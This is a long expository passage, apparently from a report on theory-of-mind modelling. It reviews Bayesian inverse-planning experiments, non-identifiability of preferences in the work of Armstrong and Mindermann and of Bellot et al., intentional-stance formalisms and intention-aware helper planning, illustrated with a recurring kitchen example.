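Cognitive scientists have tested inverse planning by comparing its probabilities with the judgements of people who watch the same behaviour. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. In one condition, the mouse took a direct route on all four runs. In the other, it took the same route on the first run but detoured through a particular spot on the next three. After each run, people rated on a seven-point scale which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place.

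All 16 people saw both conditions. When every run was direct, they always favoured the direct route. In the other condition, they began with the same preference and moved towards the detour with every further run. The model behaves in the same way because it starts with a prior that favours simple goals. Suppose "get the cheese" is initially 100 times as probable as "get the cheese by way of that spot", and each detour is ten times as probable under the second goal. After two detours the goals are equally probable, and after three the more complicated one is ten times as probable as the simple one.

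This was a weak test. Baker and colleagues fitted a curve to convert the model's odds into ratings. They did not report a correlation or compare the model with a rival. Almost any model in which evidence accumulates should produce a gradual shift.

The model also reproduces earlier findings about infants. Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues had shown infants a circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. After the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer at the same curved jump than at a straight path, which suggests that the jump surprised them. Infants who had seen the jumps without any obstacle looked equally long at both. In this second case, the model infers that the circle's goal is to pass through a point on the curve, so another jump is expected. The match is only qualitative, because looking times do not measure the probabilities that infants assign.

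*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* has a more demanding design. Baker and colleagues told people that they were watching aliens, each moving towards one of three marked places in a maze. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In the second, another 16 saw longer paths, 95 in all, and judged what the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. The models with fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals had a simpler competitor, a rule that looks only at the most recent move and guesses the place it led towards. These are the correlations with people's average ratings:

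| Model | Judging as the alien moves | Judging an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With a fixed goal, the probabilities must be the same at every point on a completed path, but people's judgements varied from point to point. This mismatch explains the low figures in the last column.

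The recent-move rule fits people's ratings almost as well as the best model does. The two give the same answer on most paths, because an alien heading for a place keeps moving towards it. They differ when the wall has a gap and the alien walks round the wall instead of going through the gap. Its next few moves may lead equally towards places A and B, and the rule then gives A and B about equal probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien on its way to B would have used the gap. The evidence that observers remember and interpret a whole path therefore comes from a small group of trials, even though the difference in overall fit is statistically significant.

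The best-fitting settings also changed between the tasks. The probability of a new goal after each action rose from 0.25 to 0.65, and β fell from 2 to 0.5, so people apparently expected the aliens in the second experiment to change goals more often and act more erratically. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed, because participants were told that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

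### Judging beliefs and desires together

The aliens always knew the maze, so these experiments could not test inferences about belief. Baker and colleagues tested those inferences in the food-truck study. They recruited 17 people for its first experiment and analysed ratings from 16, excluding one who had misunderstood the instructions. The participants saw the student take different paths round the building and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had first expected to find in the hidden parking spot.

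In the second experiment, people had to infer the state of the world from the agent's behaviour. The study recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 176, because a server error lost the rest. Participants saw 19 paths through corridors with three food carts, but not where the carts were. They knew from the instructions that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed.

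In one path, the agent goes to the north corridor, then the west one, then back to the north. People overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani one in the west and the Colombian one in the east. The agent came back because he had found the Afghani cart, his favourite, closed. If it had been in the north and open, he would have stayed there. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghani one in the east.

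Ruth's host could reason in the same way if he knew that she wanted tea but could not see into his own cupboards. She opens the left cupboard, then turns to the right one. She is 19 times as likely to do this if she saw coffee as if she saw tea, so he can assign a probability of 0.95 to the coffee being on the left.

Three simpler models competed with the full one. In the first, the agent always knows where everything is. In the second, walking costs nothing, so a long detour reveals no more about what he wants than a short one. The third involves no mental states and converts features of the movement, such as whether the agent approached a truck, directly into ratings. These are the correlations with average ratings:

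| Model | Desires | First belief | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model had ten adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. So that flexibility alone would not give it the best fit, Baker and colleagues repeatedly fitted every model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the others. The movement model still tied with the full model on beliefs, although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, one high and one low, with little variation inside either. This clustering lowers a correlation only slightly, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and ignores their scale. The movement model did much worse on the other two questions, so the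 full model's advantage is that it handles all three with a single account of the agent.

The figure of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between the first experiment's seven basic kinds of scenario, such as one in which the student checks the hidden spot and comes back. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within each kind. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for the kind of scenario, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). The correlation was 0.28 for beliefs, which varied more with the exact layout. The model therefore predicts how people's judgements differ between kinds of scenario much better than it predicts finer differences. The analysis also leaves out five of the 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so it doesn't cover how people interpret such behaviour.

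### Judging statements about belief

In everyday life, people decide whether to accept sentences about beliefs more often than they rate beliefs on a scale. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying and colleagues asked 100 people to watch a player collect keys from closed boxes to reach one of four gems. Each person saw nine of 18 scenarios and rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". A language model translated the sentences into logical formulas, and Ying and colleagues then used inverse planning to compute the probability that each formula was true of the player.

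The model's correlation with people was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for the sentences. For a version in which the player moves closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.04. When a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, people conclude that she does not think it contains one, but this version cannot draw that conclusion because it ignores keys. Rating every sentence by its prior probability gave a correlation of 0.19. A purely logical observer that knew the contents of every box, and assumed the player did too, reached 0.64.

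The good fit for sentences required an unusual prior. Suppose that coffee could be in any of three cupboards, and someone says that Ruth thinks it is in the left-hand or the middle one. If each cupboard is equally likely and Ruth knows which it is, the sentence has a probability of two-thirds before she does anything. People did not seem to allow for this. Their ratings were closer to

P(actions | sentence true) / [P(actions | sentence true) + P(actions | sentence false)]

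which equals 0.5 for any sentence when there is no evidence either way. With ordinary priors over the contents of the boxes, the correlation was 0.86. In their ratings, people therefore seem to have reported how strongly the behaviour supported a claim instead of how probable the claim was.

In this first study, the player always knew where the keys were, so a belief could never be false. The later version, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, allowed players to be ignorant or wrong. Ying and colleagues had 42 people write sentences about a player's beliefs. Another 94 people rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and 104 rated sentences about her initial beliefs. The analysis excludes seven of the 94 and five of the 104 because they did so poorly at guessing the goal.

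| Model | Present beliefs | First beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| No planning for keys | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player knows everything | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, with sample ratings from people | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, at its best | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The model in which the player knows everything had reached a correlation of 0.92 in the earlier study. Its sharp drop here shows how much a high correlation depends on the scenarios. A model can match people almost perfectly when nobody is mistaken and still be of no use when someone holds a mistaken belief. The two language models, from OpenAI and Google, date from 2024, so their scores don't show what newer ones can do.

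In one scenario, the player begins by walking away from box 3, and people and the full model both rate "The player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely than not. She then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3. Both now rate that statement much lower, but their ratings of "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fall by less. She may have been sure at the start that box 3 was empty, or she may only have thought that box 2 was the better one to try first.

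Ying and colleagues also tested the model on all 469 sentences left after removing unsuitable ones, including those nobody had rated. The model scored a sentence higher in the scenario that the sentence described than in another scenario with the same map about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did so for 59% of the sentences about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs. Many of the model's failures were ties, in which the sentence was plausible in both scenarios.

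The model counts a true belief as knowledge, while people also seem to care whether the player had good grounds for it. It also draws every logical consequence of a belief, which people do not.

### What a good fit shows

The researchers invented the student in the food-truck study and drew his path, just as they drew those of the mouse and the aliens, so he had no real belief about the Mexican truck against which to check an inference. Ying and colleagues did assign each player a goal in their experiments, and participants earned a bonus for guessing it, but the correlations still compare the model with people's ratings. These results therefore support a claim about observers, which is that when people explain behaviour, their judgements resemble those of someone who assumes the agent is roughly rational and reasons backwards from its actions.

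The framework in Baker's 2012 doctoral thesis assumes that people tacitly expect others to plan and act rationally in certain situations, not that people always do so. Observers then explain an action by finding the beliefs and desires that make it look most rational. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues add that such a model could correctly describe how people interpret others' behaviour in some area of life even if people do not behave rationally there. They suggest that experiments in which people violate the rules of rational choice are so striking because we credit ourselves and others with more rationality than we have.

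In the kitchen example, the model could agree with human observers and still be wrong about Ruth. Suppose that she habitually opens the left-hand cupboard and then the right-hand one whenever she enters a kitchen, whatever she wants. Her two moves then give no evidence about what she wants, and the probability that she wants tea should still be 0.50. A psychologist who asked a hundred onlookers might well find that they put it near 0.95, very close to the model's estimate.

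Baker and colleagues think that for simple tasks like walking to get food, people's expectations may be accurate as well as rational, because planning and interpreting such movements are both very old abilities. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

The results also leave open how observers reach their judgements. The computer program considers every combination of belief and desire at once, and Baker and colleagues do not claim that people do the same. Someone watching the student might first treat all his possible beliefs as equally likely, work out what he wants from his whole path, and then use that to infer what he had expected to find. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) objects that existing accounts take for granted the step of working out what someone knows. It proposes modelling that step by the order in which the person gained access to information, and letting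 a failed attempt to understand someone influence later attempts. It includes a working program to show that the theory is coherent, but the program is not yet evidence that people reason this way.

The studies are also limited as evidence about observers. They compare models with average ratings, and an average of 0.5 may come from people who all think the odds are even or from a group split equally between people who are sure of opposite answers. Tenenbaum is an author of all five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

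To test the claim about agents, researchers need people whose goals or beliefs they can establish independently. They can establish goals by assigning the task, as in the Linux records that Han and Pereira used or the maze routes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues collected from people. Beliefs are harder to establish. The host could control what Ruth sees before she enters the kitchen, or ask her where she thinks the tea is, and then check his inference from her movements against what she saw or said.

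## When behaviour fits several combinations of belief and intention

When Ruth opened the left-hand cupboard, her host could not tell whether she wanted coffee and expected to find it there, or wanted tea and expected to find tea there. Her second move distinguished between the two explanations, because by then she had seen the coffee.

Observing more moves does not always help. Suppose that Ruth never opens a cupboard. Instead, the host asks her every morning which one she would go to for her drink, and she points. She points left with probability 0.92 whether she wants coffee and is 90% sure the coffee is on the left, or wants tea and is 90% sure the tea is on the left. After a year the host will be nearly certain that she expects her drink on the left, but he will know no more about which drink she wants than he did on the first day.

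Ruth's second move in the kitchen was 19 times as likely under one explanation as under the other. In the pointing game, every answer is equally likely under both, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however long the game lasts. A hidden quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if its different values would produce different patterns in enough of that data. Ruth's intention is therefore identifiable from her moves among the cupboards but not from her pointing.

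The host can resolve the ambiguity in the pointing game by letting Ruth look inside the cupboards. It is harder to say whether some uncertainty would remain even if he could watch her in every possible kitchen.

### The same behaviour with the opposite reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it would. They first set aside two milder problems. If Ruth valued every drink twice as much, she would still rank them in the same order, so an observer who cannot detect the difference loses little. If he has only seen her choose between coffee and tea, he does not know how she ranks cocoa, but he can find out by offering her that choice too.

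The problem arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. Suppose he has everything that observation could provide, namely the agent's complete policy π and full knowledge of the environment. He can predict her every action, but he still wants to know her reward R and her planner p, the rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

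For every pair that fits, another one fits with the opposite reward. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose that a cup of coffee and a cup of tea stand on the table in plain view, and Ruth always takes the coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of Ruth | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | What she takes |
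|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the higher reward | coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the lower reward | coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes coffee whatever the rewards are | coffee |

Adding noise does not help distinguish the two accounts. With β = 3 and values of 1 and 0, the softmax policy gives coffee a probability of 0.95. With β = −3 and values of −1 and 0, the probability is the same, because the policy depends only on the product of β and the value. If the anti-rational Ruth also plans her later moves to get as little reward as possible, the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every kitchen.

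A host who believes the first account should bring Ruth coffee, and one who believes the second should bring her tea. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if every reward remains possible, then whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, if Ruth's rewards are 1 for one drink and −1 for the other, a host who chooses by tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whereas one who always brings the wrong drink loses 2.

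### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.

Some useless pairs are almost that simple. A few lines added to a program for Ruth's policy can define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair describes her as perfectly rational, but it gives the host no information about her preferences beyond a list of her actions. The indifferent account is just as easy to write.

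A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each product and each person. It would also have to separate bias from preference, and people disagree about where that line falls, across and within cultures. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture with supporting evidence, but the results about useless and opposite pairs are proved for programming languages that can express operations such as negation and finding a maximum in a few symbols.

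Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit. Ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But there is no reason to expect the sensible pair to be shorter, since a program that takes the lowest reward is as short as one that takes the highest.

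### Assumptions about people

The anti-rational Ruth is implausible, and the models in earlier sections exclude her by requiring β to be positive. If the host does the same, Ruth's choice of coffee is good evidence that she prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to this assumption, but they argue that the host has to start with it because he could not have learned it from her behaviour. They hope that a small set of assumptions, combined with enough data, will determine the rest.

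Choosing how much to assume is difficult. The assumption that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, as the example of the smoker who wishes to quit showed. Listing particular biases, as Evans and colleagues do, requires a weaker assumption but works only if the list includes the right ones. A third approach treats biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice, and they object that it would require people's goals to be roughly the same as what evolution optimises for.

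They find a more promising source of assumptions in ordinary life. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has described some of these. According to the summary in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, we assume that people have the desires nearly everyone has, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain, and that they believe the relevant truths their experience has made available. An observer who follows these rules will reject the anti-rational Ruth at once, since she would have to seek out hunger and pain because she hates them.

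Such rules help less with the smoker. Most people want both pleasure and health, so an observer cannot infer from this which of the two she values more. Even if observers agree, they could still be wrong.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an AI system's past behaviour determines what it will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They make more generous assumptions, which remove doubt about the system's rationality and reward: it always takes the decision it expects to be best, and the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the system's own standard.

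They assume the agent acts on a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relations from which it can work out the consequences of its decisions, including in circumstances it has never met. This is a claim about how the system behaves, not how its engineers built it. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

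In their main example, the system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, and five hidden types of patient are equally common:

| Type | Blood pressure | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | bad | good |
| 2 | lower | bad | good |
| 3 | lower | good | bad |
| 4 | higher | good | good |
| 5 | lower | bad | bad |

Suppose a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the higher level. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. For the other three types, there are no data on how either treatment works at that level, so the system must rely on its world model to predict the results. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under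 the second, and the observer cannot tell which model it has.

The observer can still work out limits on the system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0. Treatment 1 works for both types whose blood pressure was already higher, who make up 40% of patients, and treatment 0 works for one of those types, which makes up 20%. How the treatments affect the other 60% is unknown. If treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none, treatment 1 is worse by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the reverse holds, treatment 1 is better by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The preference must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Before seeing any data, the observer could only have said it was between −1 and 1.

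To rule out treatment 0, he would need the whole range to be above zero. Among patients with higher blood pressure, treatment 1 succeeds 50 percentage points more often. If a share q of patients already had higher blood pressure and this advantage stayed the same, the lower limit would be 0.5q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is more than two-thirds. Past behaviour is a better guide when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. Whenever the limits do not rule out a decision, two world models fit all the observations but lead to opposite choices.

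The same example shows how the limits depend on what the observer knows. The figures are the lowest possible values of each preference, and −1 means that he has learned nothing:

| Situation | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure at the higher level | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
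| The same, but the system pursues a goal that only usually matches the measured result | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% of whom are known to have higher blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

Three kinds of information would tighten the limits. The observer could watch the system in several environments, such as trials that change some relevant variables, and use the environment that gives the tightest limit for each decision. He could collect data on the new population, as in the fourth row, which has tighter limits than the fifth. Or he could learn more about the causes, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third, measured variable is accounted for.

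Some beliefs still cannot be inferred from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system believes that a patient from one group would have done equally well had they belonged to another. Behaviour in the familiar environment is always compatible with both this belief and a belief in a large difference, because the data record only what happened to each patient, not what would have happened if that patient had belonged to the other group.

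These limits are for the worst case, in which every world model that fits the behaviour counts as possible, however strange. An observer with good reasons to favour some models could therefore make sharper predictions, but would be relying partly on a prior.

### Looking inside the system

An observer who can examine the agent's internal workings has more to go on. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when someone may interpret a physical system as an agent with beliefs and a goal. Their system is a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state and produces an output that depends on that state. To interpret it, the observer chooses a POMDP and assigns a belief to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

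- Whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief assigned to the old state.
- In every internal state, the output is the best action in the POMDP for the belief assigned to that state.

One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. In state 0, the machine produces output 1, and if it then receives input 1, its state changes to 0.25. In the chosen POMDP, output 1 from state 0 makes the two hidden values equally likely, and input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 if the hidden value is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25, which matches the machine's new state. A full check repeats this for every state and input.

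A machine can be rational with a completely wrong model of its surroundings, even one whose hidden variable does not exist, as long as it updates and acts consistently with that model. But this internal consistency does not determine what the machine's beliefs are about. If an observer swapped the labels "coffee" and "tea" throughout the POMDP, including in the rewards, the machine would still pass the test for consistency. Dennett makes a similar point about thermostats. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, the same simple device could regulate the water in a tank, whereas a system with richer senses and more ways of acting is much harder to connect to a different task without changing the system.

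The definition also requires exact updating, so it excludes most of the agents in this report. A guest who gives each friend's report half its proper weight would fail Biehl and Virgo's first condition if the observer chose a POMDP with the friends' true reliability, but could pass if he chose one in which the friends were less reliable. So even an observer with access to the internal state may be able to describe the same system as biased or as mistaken about the world.

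### Attributing a belief and a goal together

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) returns to an observer who knows only a system's behaviour, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer asks which beliefs and goals would make those responses the best possible.

An observer can attribute a belief and an intention together using a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that responds to the agent's actions and produces a success signal the agent cannot see. The responses represent what the agent believes about its surroundings, and the signal represents what it is trying to achieve. An attribution is permissible if the agent's policy maximises its probability of succeeding at least once in that environment. In most work on inferring rewards from behaviour, the observer knows the environment and varies only the goal. Here the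 observer varies both, which allows more freedom in interpreting the behaviour.

That freedom is very large. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every policy without randomness is the only best policy in some teleo-environment. Their construction offers a three-in-four chance of success at every step as long as the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes. After one deviation, success is impossible for ever. If Ruth opens the left-hand cupboard twice and then taps on the window, the host can suppose that she believes her happiness depends on doing precisely that. The construction resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, but moves the condition into the agent's beliefs about the world.

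An observer therefore cannot identify agents merely by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations like the one about the window will rarely be useful, but their framework provides no way to rank the permissible attributions.

### When attributed beliefs follow Bayes' rule

In the kitchen example, the filtering procedure updated Ruth's beliefs by Bayes' rule under every explanation. McGregor and colleagues show that continuing with Bayesian updating is always permissible for an agent without cognitive limits. If the agent's policy is the best one for some teleo-environment, then after any sequence of actions and observations, the rest of the policy is the best one for the updated teleo-environment.

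The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some sequence of events, a different continuation would give Ruth a better chance. Then a policy identical to hers, except that it switched to the better continuation after exactly those events, would have been better from the start, so hers was not the best.

Unusually, the update also requires the agent to assume that she has not yet succeeded. Suppose Ruth has ordered a coffee and cannot tell whether the order worked, though there is a 90% chance that it did. If it worked, machine A would give her a second cup, and if it failed, only machine B would give her a first. If all she wants is at least one cup, she should act as if she were certain that the order failed and go to machine B, because her choice matters only in that case.

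An observer can say that Ruth is certain the order failed, or that she thinks it probably worked but places no value on a second cup. These descriptions give her very different beliefs but predict exactly the same actions. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always get a description of the second kind by rewriting the goal so that success can happen only once, and that this description restores the ordinary form of Bayes' rule.

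The proof can fail for agents with limits, because switching to a better continuation may require a memory that the agent lacks. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver wants to turn off a motorway at the second exit, but the exits look identical and he cannot remember whether he has passed one. His best option is to turn off with the same probability e at each exit. He succeeds if he drives past the first exit and turns off at the second, which has probability (1 − e)·e. This is highest at e = 0.5, where he succeeds one time in four.

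Suppose he has passed the first exit. By Bayes' rule, he should now believe that the next exit is the right one. The best policy for that belief is to always turn, which requires no memory. Yet he turns only half the time, so an observer who attributes the updated belief to him can no longer describe him as doing the best he can within his limits. A second example from McGregor and colleagues shows the same result for agents with a larger but still limited memory.

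They also find that updating still works if, whenever two policies are within the agent's abilities, so is the policy of following the first and switching to the second after a particular sequence of events. An agent with limited memory will often fail this condition. For an agent like the forgetful one in the maze, the modeller therefore has to represent what the agent remembers instead of assuming that her beliefs reflect everything she has seen.

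### Checks for a modeller

The easiest way to separate what the host has learned from what he assumed is to run the inference again with different priors. If he starts with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 that Ruth wants tea, that probability is unchanged after her first move, so his conclusion still comes entirely from his assumptions. After her second move the probabilities are 0.83, 0.95 and 0.99, so his conclusion now comes mostly from her behaviour. Changing the priors cannot reveal a possibility that he left off his list, such as a negative β.

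The next method is to fit rival models of the agent's errors and compare their predictions in situations not used for fitting. This can distinguish a bias from noise, which an observer confused in the example of the two friends, but only where the models predict different choices. In that example, their predictions differed most when Ruth could see the coffee, and a typical run of a hundred such choices would favour the true model by roughly 17 to 1. The method cannot distinguish models that agree in every situation, such as the rational and anti-rational accounts of Ruth.

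Intervening on what the agent sees can separate belief from intention. If the host fits glass doors to the cupboards, he knows where Ruth thinks the drinks are, so a single choice is good evidence of which one she wants. He can then swap the drinks while she watches. She will change sides if she was looking for tea, but not if she opens the left-hand cupboard out of habit. In the medical example, the corresponding step is to let the system treat some patients who are taking the second drug. The system would then learn how the treatments work for those patients, and the observer would know what it believes about them. However, interventions cannot determine the sign of the reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

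Asking the agent is often quicker. If Ruth correctly names the drink she wants nine times in ten, her answer changes the odds by a factor of nine and would end the pointing game on the first morning. Reports can also distinguish a false belief from an unusual preference, which may produce the same behaviour. But speaking is also behaviour. An anti-rational Ruth who wanted tea would ask for coffee, so her answer is evidence only if the host assumes that she is trying to be understood. She may also be unaware of her own biases, as Alice was when she set out past the doughnut shop.

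Internal measurements can distinguish systems that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose two household robots both search the left-hand cupboard and then the right. One has an internal state that changes as Bayes' rule requires when it sees the tea, while the other only counts its moves. A modeller with access to those states can tell the robots apart without waiting for them to act differently. To conclude that the first robot's state is a belief about tea, the modeller also has to show what normally causes that state and what the robot does because of it.

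## Planning around another agent's hidden intention

So far the host has only watched Ruth. To help her, he has to choose actions of his own, and the best one usually depends on what she intends. He can treat this choice as a POMDP in which he is the agent and Ruth's intention is part of the hidden state.

Suppose the cupboards have glass doors, with the coffee on the left and the tea on the right. Ruth then always knows where the drinks are, so the host can leave her belief out of the model. His hidden state is the pair (s, i), the state of the kitchen together with her intention, and he keeps a probability w(s, i) for each pair. After he takes action h, Ruth takes action a and he receives data d, his new probabilities are

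w′(s′, i′) ∝ P(d | s′) · Σₛ,ᵢ P(i′ | i) · P(s′ | s, a, h) · P(a | s, i) · w(s, i)

This is the earlier filtering procedure with his action added. P(s′ | s, a, h) accounts for how both their actions change the kitchen, and P(i′ | i) accounts for the chance that she changes her mind. His reward also depends on i, because making coffee helps only if she wants coffee.

### When to wait

Suppose the host thinks Ruth is equally likely to want coffee or tea. Preparing the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. He can start now, or watch her next move first, which lowers the value by 0.1 because the drink will be late. Ruth opens the cupboard that holds the drink she wants 95% of the time.

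He can expect 0.5 if he starts now and 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 if he watches first. He should wait unless he is already more than 85% sure what she wants.

Two common shortcuts misjudge the value of waiting. A host who treats the most probable intention as certain never waits, because he thinks he has nothing to learn. A host who averages over the intentions, as Ying and colleagues' program does, assumes that he will know what Ruth wants after her next move, so he values waiting at 0.9. That is only slightly too high when she is about to move. But if she has sat down with a newspaper, her next move will tell him nothing, and waiting is worth 0.4. He would still value it at 0.9 and keep waiting for as long as she read.

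### A helper in a maze

Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, built an AI helper that plans directly over the probabilities of a human's possible intentions. The helper and a simulated human share a maze of 64 squares and must visit nine of them, each a subtask. Finishing a subtask adds 100 points, and each step subtracts 2.

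The model of the human has two levels. At the upper level, the human picks a subtask, which is the hidden intention. At the lower level, the human walks towards it, choosing the best of four moves with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The helper sees where the human is but not which move the human tried to make, so it sums over the possible moves when it updates its probabilities for the subtasks. When the human finishes a subtask, the helper discards its old probabilities, simulates which subtask the human would probably complete next, and mixes the result with a uniform distribution over the remaining subtasks, because the human does not always choose sensibly.

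The helper bases its decisions on both agents' positions, the list of finished subtasks and the probability of each intention. There are too many combinations to solve exactly, so Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each move. They compared it with the two shortcuts and with a helper that picks the move most probably right given its uncertainty about the intention. These are the average rewards:

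| Helper | Told the true intention | Infers the intention | Treats every intention as equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over the probabilities | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Picks the most probable move | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
| Trusts the most probable intention | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |
| Averages over intentions | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |

The planning helper did best in every column, but inferring the intention gained it only 1.79 points, less than the penalty for one step. Even without inferring the intention, it beat every rival that was given the true one. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else, such as planning for what the human might do after the present subtask. It also still saw the human's position, which gives some clue to where the human is going. The two shortcuts gained more from inference, about nine and ten points. A task in which a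 wrong guess was heavily penalised would better test whether a helper needs to know what someone intends.

### Beliefs about the helper's beliefs

In the kitchen example, Ruth ignores what the host is doing. If she instead sees him reach for the coffee and wants some, she may stay in her chair because she thinks he is making it. Staying put is then evidence about her intention, but the host can interpret it only if he considers what she believes about his plans.

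An interactive POMDP includes the other agent's beliefs in the hidden state, along with the state of the world. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the planner's own beliefs, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with each level. Suppose Ruth represents her belief about which of three cupboards holds the coffee with three particles, each carrying a probability of one third. She can then have ten different beliefs, so the host has to consider 30 pairs of a cupboard and a belief. If he also uses three particles, he can have 4,960 beliefs about those pairs. If Ruth then has beliefs about both the cupboard and which of the 4,960 beliefs the host holds, she can have about 549 billion.

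*Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2012) avoids most of this computation by assuming that the other agent sees the whole state, so the planner doesn't have to track uncertain beliefs that agent might hold about the world. Its method, the intention-aware POMDP, predicts the other agent's behaviour by levels of reasoning. At level 0, an agent treats everyone else's actions as random and chooses its best response. At each higher level, it responds to an average of the levels below. The planner works out these predictions in advance for every state.

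"Intention" here means the predicted probability of each action in each state. It is not a hidden variable, and the planner never weighs the possibility that Ruth wants coffee against the possibility that she wants tea. The planner is uncertain about the state, and the other agent's actions help to reveal it. For example, if a host could not see into his cupboards but knew that Ruth could and that she wanted coffee, he would learn where the coffee was from the door she opened.

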